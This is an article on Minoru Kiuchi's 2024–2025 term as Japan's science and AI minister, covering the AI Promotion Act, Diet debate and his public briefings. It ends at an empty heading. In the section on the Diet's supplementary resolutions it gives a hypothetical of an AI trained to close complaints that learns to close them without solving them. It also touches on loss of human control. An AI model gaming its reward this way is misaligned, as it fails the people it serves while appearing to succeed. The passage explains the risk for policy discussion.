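# Minoru Kiuchi as Japan's minister for AI and science policy, 2024 to 2025

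## Kiuchi's post and the law he was given to pass

Minoru Kiuchi (born 1965) is a Japanese politician who served as minister for science and technology policy in the cabinet of Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025. In that post he presented Japan's first general law on artificial intelligence to the Diet, the country's parliament, and answered for it in both houses. The law is Act No. 53 of 2025, the AI Promotion Act. (The Japanese government shortens the name to "AI Act", which invites confusion with the European Union's law of that name.)

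Kiuchi, a former diplomat, joined the Foreign Ministry in 1989, according to his official profile, *KIUCHI Minoru* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan), and won a lower-house seat in Shizuoka prefecture as an independent in 2003. He then sat with the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) until 2005, when he voted against the government's bill to privatise the post office and lost his seat at that year's election, according to *城内実日本成長戦略担当相はどんな人か* (日本時事新聞, 2026). He returned in 2009, again as an independent, and has won Shizuoka 7th district for the LDP since 2012. He had twice been a deputy minister, for foreign affairs and for the environment, but had never been in the cabinet before joining Ishiba's in 2024. *Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru Names First Cabinet* (Nippon.com, 2024) lists him as one of 13 newcomers.

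The post bundled several portfolios. A table of duties from the Cabinet Office (2024) shows what came with each:

- Economic security, including the laws on protecting sensitive economic information and on surveying land near important sites.
- Science and technology policy, which took in the government's main science council, the Atomic Energy Commission and medical research strategy, along with the disposal of abandoned chemical weapons.
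- Space policy.
- Intellectual property strategy.
- "Cool Japan", the promotion of Japanese culture and products abroad.

Although AI is not in that table, Kiuchi took it on through science policy, because the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat was drafting the bill. He gained the separate title of minister for AI strategy only in September 2025. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Ministers* (2024), Masaaki Taira was responsible for the related areas of digital policy and cybersecurity. The internal affairs and industry ministries jointly maintained the government's existing AI guidelines for business.

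Kiuchi was a minister of state for special missions, a post that exists only in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's own department. Such a minister coordinates a policy area across the ministries but does not run a ministry dedicated to it. Mamoru Maekawa, a former senior Cabinet Office official, describes four legal powers of the post in his history *経済財政諮問会議の理念と発足までの経緯（2）* (2019). The minister may ask other ministers for documents and explanations, send them formal recommendations, and demand reports on what they did in response. If that fails, he may ask the prime minister to direct them.

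A minister in Kiuchi's post cannot give other ministers orders. Maekawa writes that some of those who worked on the law creating these posts wanted to allow it, but others prevailed with the view that only the prime minister may do so. The ministries cannot veto the Cabinet Office's coordination, because it rests on the prime minister's authority, but in practice the office has to persuade them. Kiuchi could therefore assemble a bill that touched every ministry, but he could not order the health ministry to rewrite its rules on medical devices.

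### How the bill came about

Most of the thinking behind the bill predated Kiuchi's appointment. The government launched the AI Strategy Council, an expert panel under the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, on 11 May 2023. The Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) records that a year later the council discussed a paper on AI rules with Sanae Takaichi, Kiuchi's predecessor as science minister. A study group on AI rules, also under Matsuo, began work on 2 August 2024. It met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses.

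In November 2024, before the group had finished, officials were explaining an outline of the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets the wording of government bills. Their briefing paper, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2024), still had blank circles in place of names for the future plan and headquarters.

The government gave two reasons for legislating. The first was that Japan was behind in AI, with private investment of about $0.7 billion in 2023, against $67.2 billion in the United States. The second was that the public was uneasy. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use and 77% thought AI needed regulation. Officials also made a legal argument in a second briefing of January 2025, the Cabinet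 Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025). Japan already had a basic law on science and another on digital society, but neither covered the whole path from research to everyday use, and neither dealt with national security. The officials said they had modelled the bill on a 2014 law promoting medical research.

On 26 December 2024 the council and the study group met for half an hour at the prime minister's office to approve a draft interim report. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), include a short opening speech by Kiuchi. He said that AI was developing at a dizzying pace and that speed mattered for handling risks as well as for competitiveness and innovation, and he announced a public consultation. One member, speaking about consumers, asked for strict legal rules against AI-assisted fraud, while another wanted the government to rely on existing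 laws and guidelines first and to consider new binding rules only for gaps it had identified industry by industry.

Ishiba closed the meeting by telling ministers, with Kiuchi in the lead, to prepare a bill that would speed up innovation and deal with risk. He also named its main parts: a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, guidelines in line with international principles, investigations of malicious cases, and collection of information from developers. He had announced the law's outline a day before the consultation opened. Ten minutes after the meeting ended, Kiuchi chaired the first meeting of an interministerial group on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 1 回）議事要旨* (2024).

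The consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, largely about false information and regulation. Thirty-eight companies and associations sent 340, many asking the government not to go too far with investigations and third-party certification. The secretariat added passages in response, including one on retraining workers and one noting that some rules elsewhere require labels on AI-generated content. It told the members that the substance had not changed.

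Kiuchi spoke at the start and end of the meeting of 4 February 2025 that approved the final report. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), he took the number of comments as proof of strong public interest and said it had renewed his resolve to press on with legislation. He promised a legal system that could serve as a model for the world, in the country where AI is easiest to develop and use, and said he aimed to submit the bill in the current Diet session. Only the remark about his resolve is personal. The promises follow Ishiba's December speech, at points nearly word for word.

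The cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February. The Diet passed it on 28 May, and most of it took effect on 4 June.

### What the Act provides

The Act is short, with 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. Its official English version is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

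Article 3 sets out the basic principles. Japan is to keep its own ability to research and develop AI and to make its AI industries more competitive, partly for national security. Policy is to cover everything from basic research to daily use, and Japan is to try to lead in international cooperation. The fourth paragraph, on risk, states that AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways can aid crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and it calls for transparency and "other necessary measures".

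The Act's main provision for companies is Article 7, which covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or who uses AI in a business. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Universities and research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) need only endeavor to cooperate. The stronger wording for businesses was deliberate. Officials argued in the January briefing that businesses carry AI from the laboratory into society and should have an explicit duty.

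Article 13 requires the national government to issue guidelines that follow the intent of international norms. Officials had in mind the norms of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, and further principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. All are voluntary. The nearest thing to a check is a reporting framework in which developers describe how they carry out the code. The G7 settled its basic workings in December 2024. By then, 55 countries and regions had joined a wider "Friends Group" in support of the process.

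Article 16 has the most bearing on harm. Under it, the government is to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. On that basis it is to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, "or take other necessary measures". The scope of those last words is debatable. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group, thinks the government could publish the name of a malicious company under this article (*AI新法を読み解く*, 2025). The Cabinet Office's one-page *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) also suggests this, since it lists "announcement" next to guidance and advice.

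The Act's remaining provisions are administrative. Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet must approve. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025, after Kiuchi had left the post. Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters may request documents and other help from government bodies and, where it finds this particularly necessary, from anyone else (Article 25). A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working and to act on the results. It sets no date for the review, whereas Japan's privacy law comes up for review every three years.

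The Act contains no penalties. It does not ban any use of AI or classify systems by risk. Developers need no licence and have no legal duty to test a model, publish information about it or report an accident. Officials have no power to enter a company's premises, compel it to hand over documents or order it to withdraw a product. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines, but the Act does not require companies to follow them. Developers' one firm duty is to cooperate, and the Act attaches no consequence to refusing. Fukuoka calls that duty a statement of principle.

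Fukuoka does not consider this a defect. He argues that AI in a medical device and AI in a car raise different problems, and that the laws on medicines and road vehicles can set rules and penalties more carefully than a single statute could. He also mentions that penalties might deter companies from new work. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only where the other laws are ready for AI, and he concedes that some lag behind.

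### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an app that clones voices. Fraudsters use it to imitate people's grandchildren on the telephone and ask the grandparents for money. The company knows and does nothing. (Fraud with a synthetic voice was one of the examples of misuse that officials gave in the January briefing.)

Under Article 16 the government can study the case. It can ask the company how the app works and what checks it makes, and Article 7 requires the company to cooperate. Officials can then advise the company, for example, to confirm that people have agreed to having their voices copied or to mark the output as synthetic, and can cite the Article 13 guidelines as the standard. They can also warn the public and perhaps name the company.

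If the company still refuses, the Act provides no further measures against it. Police and prosecutors can pursue the fraudsters under the Penal Code. Victims who want their money back have to sue under civil law, and if the company mishandled the recordings, the privacy regulator may have grounds to act. Where no existing law fits, Article 10 requires the government to take the necessary legislative measures, which in practice means submitting another bill to the Diet.

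In January 2026, the Japanese government asked X Corp. for immediate improvements over sexualised images from its AI service, Grok. Kimi Onoda, Kiuchi's successor as minister for AI strategy, said the company had not replied, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). The government also threatened "all possible measures", as Jeyup S. Kwaak reported in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (2026). The AI Promotion Act alone would allow only advice and publicity.

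### How to read a minister's answers

Much of the evidence about Kiuchi's views on AI comes from the Diet, where 日本時事新聞 counted 280 ministerial answers on all subjects from his year as economic security minister. Officials helped write most of them. Members of the Diet usually give notice of their questions, and officials then draft replies for the minister, searching the minutes of earlier sittings so that new answers do not contradict old ones. This work is routine enough that the government has built an AI tool for it, which the Digital Agency describes in *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers*.

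A polished answer from Kiuchi is therefore good evidence of the government's position but weak evidence of his own. Repetition adds little, because the drafters aim for consistency. His own views may show more when a member asks what he personally thinks, when he mentions a personal experience, or when he goes further than the agreed line.

In 2012, looking back on his vote against the post office bill, Kiuchi told a Diet committee that members should oppose a bill they think is wrong, whatever their party tells them. A minister presenting a bill for the cabinet cannot oppose it and expect to keep his job, so even if Kiuchi never criticised the AI bill in public, he may have had doubts about it.

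## Presenting and defending the AI bill in the Diet

The cabinet submitted the AI bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, and Kiuchi introduced it to the full lower house on 8 April. The lower house's Cabinet Committee examined the bill in detail and attached a list of requests for the government on 24 April. The upper house took up the bill in plenary session on 16 May. Its Cabinet Committee added a longer list of requests on 27 May, and the bill became law the next day, three months after its submission.

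The LDP and its coalition partner, Komeito, had lost their lower-house majority in October 2024, although they still controlled the upper house. The government therefore needed some opposition members to vote for the AI bill or at least abstain. The final Act still had no penalties, but the two committees asked the government to study stronger measures later.

### The speech of 8 April and the government's figures

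Most bills in the Diet go straight to a committee, and a minister explains a bill to the full chamber only when the steering committee thinks it important enough. According to 日本時事新聞's profile of him, Kiuchi said in his speech that economic and social development would depend on AI and that it also mattered for national security. Both points are also in the bill's basic principles.

The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill backed the government's two reasons for legislating, Japan's lag in AI and public unease, with international comparisons.

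| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Germany | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given | Stanford University, AI Index Report 2024 |
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% | Communications ministry, 2024 white paper |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% | Communications ministry, 2024 white paper |
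| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% | KPMG, Trust in AI, 2023 |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% | KPMG, Trust in AI, 2023 |

Japan ranked twelfth for private investment in AI. Britain, in third place, attracted about $3.8 billion, more than five times as much. The United States attracted nearly a hundred times as much as Japan, and the size of its economy, between six and seven times Japan's in 2023, explains only a small part of that gap. The Stanford measure somewhat exaggerates Japan's weakness because it counts investment in AI start-ups but leaves out the internal research spending of large companies, which do much of Japan's research.

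The usage figures are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how a country finances its companies. They also show that Japan lagged further behind the United States in use by individuals than in use by businesses. About half of Japanese companies used generative AI, compared with 85% of American companies, but individual Americans were five times as likely to use it as Japanese people were.

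### Did the public ask for this law?

The government used the two KPMG figures to argue that Japan needed a new law alongside its criminal code and industry-specific laws, and the figures support that limited claim.

They give much weaker support to the law that Kiuchi presented. Someone who told KPMG that AI needed regulation may well have wanted more than a duty to cooperate with the government. Across the four countries in the summary, demand for regulation rises at each step as confidence in the current rules falls, from China to Japan. Four countries are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that many Japanese respondents wanted protection they thought they lacked.

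The government could reply that neither survey question mentioned penalties. A person can want regulation and be content with official guidelines, or distrust existing laws without knowing how much they cover. If the problem was ignorance of the law, explaining and enforcing it might reassure people more than new fines would. This is a fair defence, but it also weakens the government's own use of the survey, because answers too vague to support penalties are also too vague to support a law without them.

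The two parts of the government's case support each other if unease about AI keeps people from using it, because a reassuring law would then also raise use. The American figures do not fit that theory well. Only 30% of Americans thought the current rules made AI safe, the second-lowest share of the four, yet 46% of Americans used generative AI. Low confidence in the rules may discourage some people in Japan, but much of the difference in use must have another cause, such as the quality of the services in Japanese.

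### No penalties, and a question about sexual images

Critics had objected before Kiuchi's speech that the bill lacked force. *AI Bill* (2025), a Yomiuri Shimbun editorial published in The Japan News in March 2025, described the bill as a shift by a government that had been wary of regulating AI by law. But the newspaper thought the government still put development first, and it urged the ruling and opposition parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective.

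On 27 May, the day before the bill passed, Toshiko Takeya of Komeito asked Kiuchi in the upper house Cabinet Committee whether the bill contained measures that could prevent people from possessing child pornography made with generative AI, or from distributing such material and private sexual images. The page *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* on 国会まるごとナビ, a website that summarises Diet debates, quotes the question and the reply from the official minutes.

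Kiuchi's answer followed the order the government had built into the bill. The authorities would first use existing law, in this case the Penal Code and the laws on child pornography and "revenge porn". Where existing law was hard to apply and people's rights and interests were at risk, the government expected to investigate under Article 16 and then give guidance, advice and information.

Takeya had asked about prevention, but the powers Kiuchi described would mostly apply after officials had noticed a problem. He cited no provision that would stop a company from offering a tool for making such images. As 国会まるごとナビ also notes, he gave no time limit for removing images or helping victims, and no criteria for deciding when an investigation's findings should lead to a new law.

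Kiuchi's answer was in one respect broader than Article 16 of the bill, which refers to cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. He spoke of cases in which an infringement might occur, so on his reading the government could approach the maker of an app before anyone had complained of harm. The difference may be only an official's choice of words, but later officials can cite a minister's explanation in committee when they want to act early.

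Kiuchi had been a demanding questioner himself as a backbencher. 日本時事新聞 recounts his long campaign against a proposed body to help victims of human rights violations. By June 2012 he had questioned six justice ministers about the plan, and he said then that he might support it if he received a persuasive answer. His reply to Takeya was accurate about what the AI bill allowed, but in Takeya's place he would probably have asked again.

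The upper house committee went further than he had in the resolution it adopted that day. It called for strict enforcement against pornographic deepfakes, especially those using images of children, more requests to websites to delete illegal material, and an easier process for victims to file criminal complaints. The lower house committee had made a similar request in April but had not mentioned the burden of filing a complaint.

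### Companies that ignore advice, and companies abroad

Kiuchi's answer relied on guidance and advice, which left open what to do about a company that ignored them. Both committees raised this issue. In April the lower house committee asked the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignore guidance on matters that could pose a serious risk, and to act on its conclusions.

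The upper house committee widened the request in May. It dropped the condition about serious risk, added foreign companies, and recommended closer international cooperation in dealing with them. The addition matters because foreign companies supply most of the generative AI services used in Japan, as both committees observed. A Japanese official can send advice to a developer in California, but that developer has less reason than a domestic company to worry about its relations with a Japanese ministry.

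The committees also asked government and industry to develop services based on large language models built for Japanese, partly because existing services had trouble producing good Japanese. Such services would reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, but would give the government no new power over those suppliers.

Besides pressing for tougher treatment of business, both committees warned officials investigating a company not to demand too much disclosure or impose heavy burdens, and asked them to protect trade secrets. They wanted companies that already report under the Hiroshima AI Process not to have to report the same things twice. They also asked the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI as well as the risks. These requests are close to the position Kiuchi was defending, and they help explain how a bill without penalties could attract support beyond the coalition.

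The committees' main request on future regulation was that the government should consider a risk-based approach if a new risk appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. Under this approach, which the EU's law broadly follows, rules become stricter as the danger increases. The Act's review clause gave the government an occasion to consider it.

### Personal data, copyright and jobs

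The committees accepted the government's aim of using AI more widely in public services but asked it to protect personal information and other rights while doing so. The upper house committee also asked for technology to reduce discrimination and the spread of false information, and for companies to do more to prevent inappropriate output.

The argument over personal data continued after Kiuchi had left the post. In June 2026 the Communist member Mikishi Daimon criticised a bill that would let organisations share sensitive information, such as medical histories, with names attached and without the person's consent, to produce statistics, including for AI development. *ＡＩの人権侵害 規制を* (2026), an article in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, reported his argument that the state should regulate AI's violations of human rights by law and stop leaving the matter to private companies. The bill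 was different, but the dispute involved the same choice between voluntary restraint and legal duties that the Diet had faced in 2025.

Copyright was a different difficulty, because the AI bill did not change copyright law. Both committees asked the government to look at what other countries were doing and to consider changing the law where necessary. Their request also covered publicity rights, which let well-known people control the commercial use of their names and faces. In May the upper house committee added that the government should take particular care to protect rights holders, which the lower house committee had not asked for.

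Only the upper house committee's list covered jobs. The committee cited fears that AI would replace workers and widen economic inequality. It asked the government to analyse the effects on employment, support new industries and promote retraining. It also warned public bodies and companies against using greater efficiency as an easy reason to cut staff. These requests were mild for a government that wanted AI to relieve labour shortages, since they set no limit on redundancies and gave workers no new rights.

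The same committee also asked the government to plan data centres around the supply of electricity and to make sure developers tell residents about waste heat and loss of sunlight.

### The supplementary resolutions and AI alignment

The committees made all these requests in supplementary resolutions, which are lists of points a Diet committee attaches to a bill on approving it. The lower house resolution has 15 items and the upper house resolution has 20, many of them copied almost word for word from the lower house list. The upper house resolution has a slightly firmer opening, in which the committee told the government to take appropriate measures on its points. The lower house committee had told the government to bear its points in mind when carrying out the law.

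Neither resolution is part of the Act. They impose no legal duties on companies, and citizens cannot enforce them against the government in court. Their force is political, because members can ask the minister in later hearings what the government has done about them. By custom, the responsible minister tells the committee immediately after it adopts a resolution that the government will respect its intent. Ministers give this assurance routinely, so it is poor evidence of what any of them thinks about a particular item.

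The first item is the same in both resolutions. In it, the committees made human dignity a precondition for developing and using AI, in line with the government's existing principles for a human-centred AI society. They then asked the government to promote research and development based on AI alignment, which they defined as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The Act does not use the term "AI alignment".

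Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems, often by rewarding measurable results, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system may learn to produce those results in ways its developers did not want. For example, a customer-service system trained to close as many complaints as possible might learn to close them without solving anyone's problem. With a more capable system that can act on its own, the same kind of mistake could do much more damage and be harder to reverse.

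The human purposes and human ethics in the committees' definition can conflict. A system that served a fraudster's purposes would help with the fraud, while one that followed common ethical standards would refuse. The resolutions do not settle whose purposes should prevail or who should decide. That may be reasonable in a request for research, since alignment researchers study these questions.

The request is also modest, as the committees attached no budget or deadline to it and named no body to do the work. They did not ask the government to make developers test whether their systems are aligned, or to keep systems that fail off the market. The item also does not mention advanced AI escaping human control. Alignment research is relevant to that danger, but a member could support the item out of concern about biased or offensive chatbots without believing that AI might one day act against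 humanity.

The alignment clause was written by the committees, not by Kiuchi, and the bill he presented referred to transparency and proper use. The clause's appearance in both houses shows that by the spring of 2025 the idea was acceptable enough in Japanese politics for two committees to put it at the head of their requests. It does not show that each house reached the idea independently, because the upper house committee reused much of the April list.

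### After the vote

On 2 June, five days after the bill passed, Kiuchi opened a meeting of the AI Strategy Council that Ishiba also attended. According to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), he reminded the members that the government had based the bill on their interim report from February. The Cabinet Office's page about the law records that the Act took full effect on 1 September, when the provisions on the headquarters came into force. The page also links to both supplementary resolutions.

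The objection about penalties was raised again within about a year. In July 2026 Sanae Takaichi, by then prime minister, said the government would review the Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She cited the use of such systems in cyberattacks as a new risk.

A Cabinet Office working group presented a first draft of the changes on 11 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that businesses with AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties. An outline released a week later concentrated on AI that could help with cyberattacks or with terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials. According to 日本時事新聞, penalties would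 apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, and foreign companies would be covered too.

These are proposals, and the Diet has not yet changed the Act. They suggest that the critics of 2025 were right that the Act provides no way to deal with a company that refuses to cooperate, and that its reach over developers abroad is uncertain. They are less of a defeat for Kiuchi's bill because it provided for its own review and AI systems had since become much more capable. The drafts also leave much of the 2025 debate unresolved. A duty aimed at the most powerful models would do little about a small app that makes sexual images of real people, the kind of harm Takeya had asked Kiuchi to prevent.

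## What Kiuchi told the public about AI's risks and Japan's competitive position

On 30 July 2025, two months after the Diet passed the AI bill, Kiuchi briefed foreign journalists on the government's science policy. The government chose the subjects for this briefing, whereas members had chosen them in the Diet, so his slides are a useful record of how the government wanted to present AI's risks and Japan's position to people abroad.

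The session lasted an hour, including consecutive interpretation of Kiuchi's Japanese into English. Journalists from China, France, Indonesia, Taiwan and the United States attended, according to Foreign Press Center Japan's *Video Report* (2025). In its notice, *Japan’s Latest Science and Technology Policy* (2025), the centre had invited journalists to send questions a week ahead so that it could pass them to Kiuchi, which gave him a chance to prepare his answers, much as in the Diet. The centre's page on the session has a video but no transcript.

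### Benefits and risks on the slides

In *Japan’s Latest Science and Technology Policies* (2025), the English slides for the briefing, Kiuchi grouped AI's benefits under five headings:

- Better services, such as earlier detection of disease and teaching materials suited to each student.
- Relief for labour shortages, with AI answering inquiries and doing some inspection and monitoring.
- Less office work, such as summarising, translating and drafting.
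- Help with global problems. Disasters and pandemics are here, but so are profitable farming and national security.
- Innovation, such as new materials and drugs.

He then listed seven risks. The slides do not pair them with policies, so the table matches each risk with the most closely related measure elsewhere in the presentation.

| Risk | Kind | Nearest measure in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Easier and more sophisticated crime | Misuse | Analysing cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then advising businesses |
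| Leaks of confidential data and improper use of personal data | Misuse or carelessness | Rules for the government's own use of AI, and a chief AI officer in each ministry |
| More sophisticated cyberattacks | Misuse | Research and tools from Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Misuse and social harm | Guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process |
| Effects on jobs | Social harm | Support for workers with AI skills |
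| Effects on education | Social harm | None |
| Copyright infringement | Misuse and social harm | None beyond existing laws |

The education measures in the slides are for training AI and semiconductor specialists, and would not address pupils having chatbots write their essays. The measure on cyberattacks is a better match than the English slides suggest. In English, the institute is to study "AI appropriateness", but in the Cabinet Office's Japanese version, it is to study AI security.

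Kiuchi listed the replacement of human work by AI as both a cure for labour shortages and a risk to jobs. He returned to this on 19 September, at the first meeting of a new expert panel on AI strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he responded to members' comments by saying that AI would inevitably change the structure of industry. He wanted the government to have a "big picture" of employment and income distribution so that it would not have to improvise. The phrase came from Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had suggested planning for a future in which AI and robots generate about 30% of GDP.

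Kiuchi also suggested that young employees could mentor senior managers who struggle to keep up with AI, and learn from the managers' practical experience in return. The minutes record no member raising this before him, so the idea is more likely to be his own than anything on the slides.

### Loss of human control

The risks Kiuchi listed come from people misusing AI or from its spread through society. He did not include loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. Both Diet committees had asked for research on AI alignment that spring, but the slides do not mention alignment among the government's AI research measures.

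Kiuchi's slides cover the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024. The institute had published guides to evaluating the safety of AI systems and to red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Such tests can reveal behaviour that operators would find hard to control, but the slides do not give that as a reason for testing.

The minutes of five government meetings on AI between February and September 2025 do not show him raising the subject either. He came closest in two general remarks. On 14 May he told the ministries that AI was changing so fast that unforeseen events could occur, according to the Cabinet Office. He proposed to keep applying existing laws and guidelines and to track how people were using AI. On 2 June he asked the AI Strategy Council what "humanity or the Japanese" should protect as AI advanced, according to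 the Cabinet Office's record. Those who took up the question spoke of dignity, diversity, free speech and democracy, but not human control. Matsuo, the chairman, repeated the question in his closing speech, so it was probably part of the official agenda.

When the cabinet met as the AI Strategic Headquarters on 12 September, the internal affairs minister, Seiichiro Murakami, mentioned warnings that humans could become unable to control AI. He asked for a thorough study of other countries' strategies before Japan wrote its own, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Kiuchi, speaking later in the meeting, promised guidelines that would keep to a human-centred view of AI but did not address Murakami's point.

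These records don't rule out that Kiuchi spoke about loss of control. The minutes are summaries, and he may have discussed it at press conferences or in his answers to the foreign journalists. The records are better evidence of the government's priorities. Murakami's remark shows that a minister could raise the danger in cabinet without embarrassment, yet the list of risks that the government showed to the foreign press did not include it.

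### "The world's most AI-friendly country"

The briefing's title contained a promise to make Japan the "World's Most AI-Friendly Country". The slogan came from the Liberal Democratic Party, whose AI project team used it in the subtitle of its white paper of 11 April 2024, before Kiuchi joined the cabinet. In a summary titled *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), the team also called for Japan to promote competitiveness and safety together. Masaaki Taira, later digital minister alongside Kiuchi, has the summary on his website. He used the slogan himself at the meeting of 4 February 2025 and explained it as minimising AI's risks and maximising its benefits, according to the Cabinet Office.

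On his Japanese slides, Kiuchi promised to make Japan the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. "AI-friendly" is a loose translation of that phrase. The original makes clearer that the promise is to developers and users, and it leaves out people who do neither but whose faces, jobs or savings AI may affect.

Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo objected to this omission at the meeting of 19 September and asked the government to add the word "trustworthy". She argued that Japan had earned international trust by mediating between American enthusiasm for innovation and European regulation, and that the slogan should reflect this. The English version of the first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), joins the two ideas by presenting the government's pursuit of "Trustworthy AI" as a way to become the most AI-friendly country. Ema was not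 solely responsible for this, because Ishiba had made reliability one of the plan's four themes a week before she spoke.

### Can Japan promote AI and control its risks at the same time?

Kiuchi's case for the slogan depended on the claim that controlling AI's risks also helps the industry. According to the slides, Japan must deal with both benefits and risks to make its AI industry more competitive. The reasoning is that reassured people use AI more, which gives Japanese companies customers and experience.

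One member of the February meeting gave a good reason to believe this, saying that a single serious accident could suddenly make people afraid to use AI at all. But the American survey figures on trust and use are a reason for caution.

Cases in which safety and promotion conflict are harder. Another member said in February that innovation and regulation were not necessarily opposed, but that where they were, the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation. For example, if some users of a popular and profitable image generator make sexual images of real people with it, strict limits on the product may protect the victims but hurt the industry. Kiuchi's slogan includes both goals without ranking them, so it leaves unclear what he would do in such a case.

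Kosterit (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, listed the lack of penalties and deepfakes among the gaps in Japan's policy. Like Fukuoka, she thought the government might name uncooperative companies, and she added that fear for their reputation might restrain them. This is plausible for a large company with customers and investors in Japan, but much less so for an anonymous app maker, who can close one app and open another under a new name.

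Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre supporting international cooperation on AI, made a different argument at the panel's September meeting. She worried about teenagers, whose minds and emotions are still developing, and about harm that might be irreversible. She wanted the government to act before such effects appeared, and companies to build safety into their products from the start. Her point is a serious problem for the after-the-fact approach Kiuchi had defended in the Diet, because a child's lost years of development, unlike money lost to fraud, cannot be restored.

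Jun Okada, a lawyer on the same panel, defended Japan's approach. He thought it was normal, and not regrettable, for law to follow technology, since legislation suits only some problems. In copyright, for example, he wanted courts to settle individual disputes, along with some use of contracts and technical measures.

An unnamed member of the AI Strategy Council had gone further on 2 June and called the lack of penalties a potential strength. The member argued that officials who can impose heavy penalties often hesitate to do so when the law is unclear, and that without penalties, officials and companies could raise problems early and investigate them without fear. The member also pointed out that amending a law can take years, by which time the problem may have changed.

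This is the best argument for the Act, but it holds only if officials are active and companies want to stay on good terms with them. The member acknowledged this by asking the new headquarters to push into legal grey areas. Harayama's and Kosterit's concerns still apply to companies that do not care what the government thinks.

Kosterit also thinks that Japan favoured strong regulation in early 2024 and then changed course, whereas the unnamed member praised the consistency of its approach. A timeline from the American think tank CSIS (2025) mostly supports the member's view. It starts with the government's 2019 principles for human-centred AI, followed by several sets of guidelines and then the business guidelines of 2024 and 2025. Politicians may have considered stricter rules in 2024, but the government had never adopted any.

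### Recruiting researchers from abroad

Three of the eight slides after the title were about attracting foreign researchers. On 4 June Ishiba had told Kiuchi to lead this effort, because cuts to research funding in the United States had made many scientists there think of leaving. The Cabinet Office cited a survey by the journal *Nature* in which about 75% of respondents were considering a move to Europe or Canada. On 13 June Kiuchi announced a package called J-RISE. Japan concluded a research agreement with Germany on 26 June.

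The headline sum for J-RISE was 100 billion yen, more than the roughly 83 billion yen the EU had set aside for a similar purpose. But *Government announces 100-billion-yen policy package for international brain circulation* (2025), a translated news report from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, shows the total covered several years and combined many existing programmes. The emergency addition was several billion yen from the returns on a university endowment fund. The resulting programme, EXPERT-J, selected 11 institutions, according to The PIE News' *Japan ramps up efforts to attract overseas researchers* (2025).

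JST's report also estimates that a senior researcher on 30 million yen a year would cost about 100 million yen annually, including three junior colleagues and start-up expenses. At that rate, the 100 billion yen would pay for 200 such researchers for five years. Tohoku University planned to hire about 500 people over five years with 30 billion yen. That is only 12 million yen per person a year if all of them stay for the full period, so the university could not have planned to hire many senior researchers at that cost.

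J-RISE was for science in general, and Kiuchi advertised it in his slides with Nobel prizes, a synchrotron, hot springs, food and bullet trains. In September Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI, told the expert panel that an attractive research vision, rather than pay and living conditions, would bring the best people to Japan. Kiuchi agreed that such a vision was indispensable and added that Japan should host more academic conferences.

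### Economic security and foreign AI

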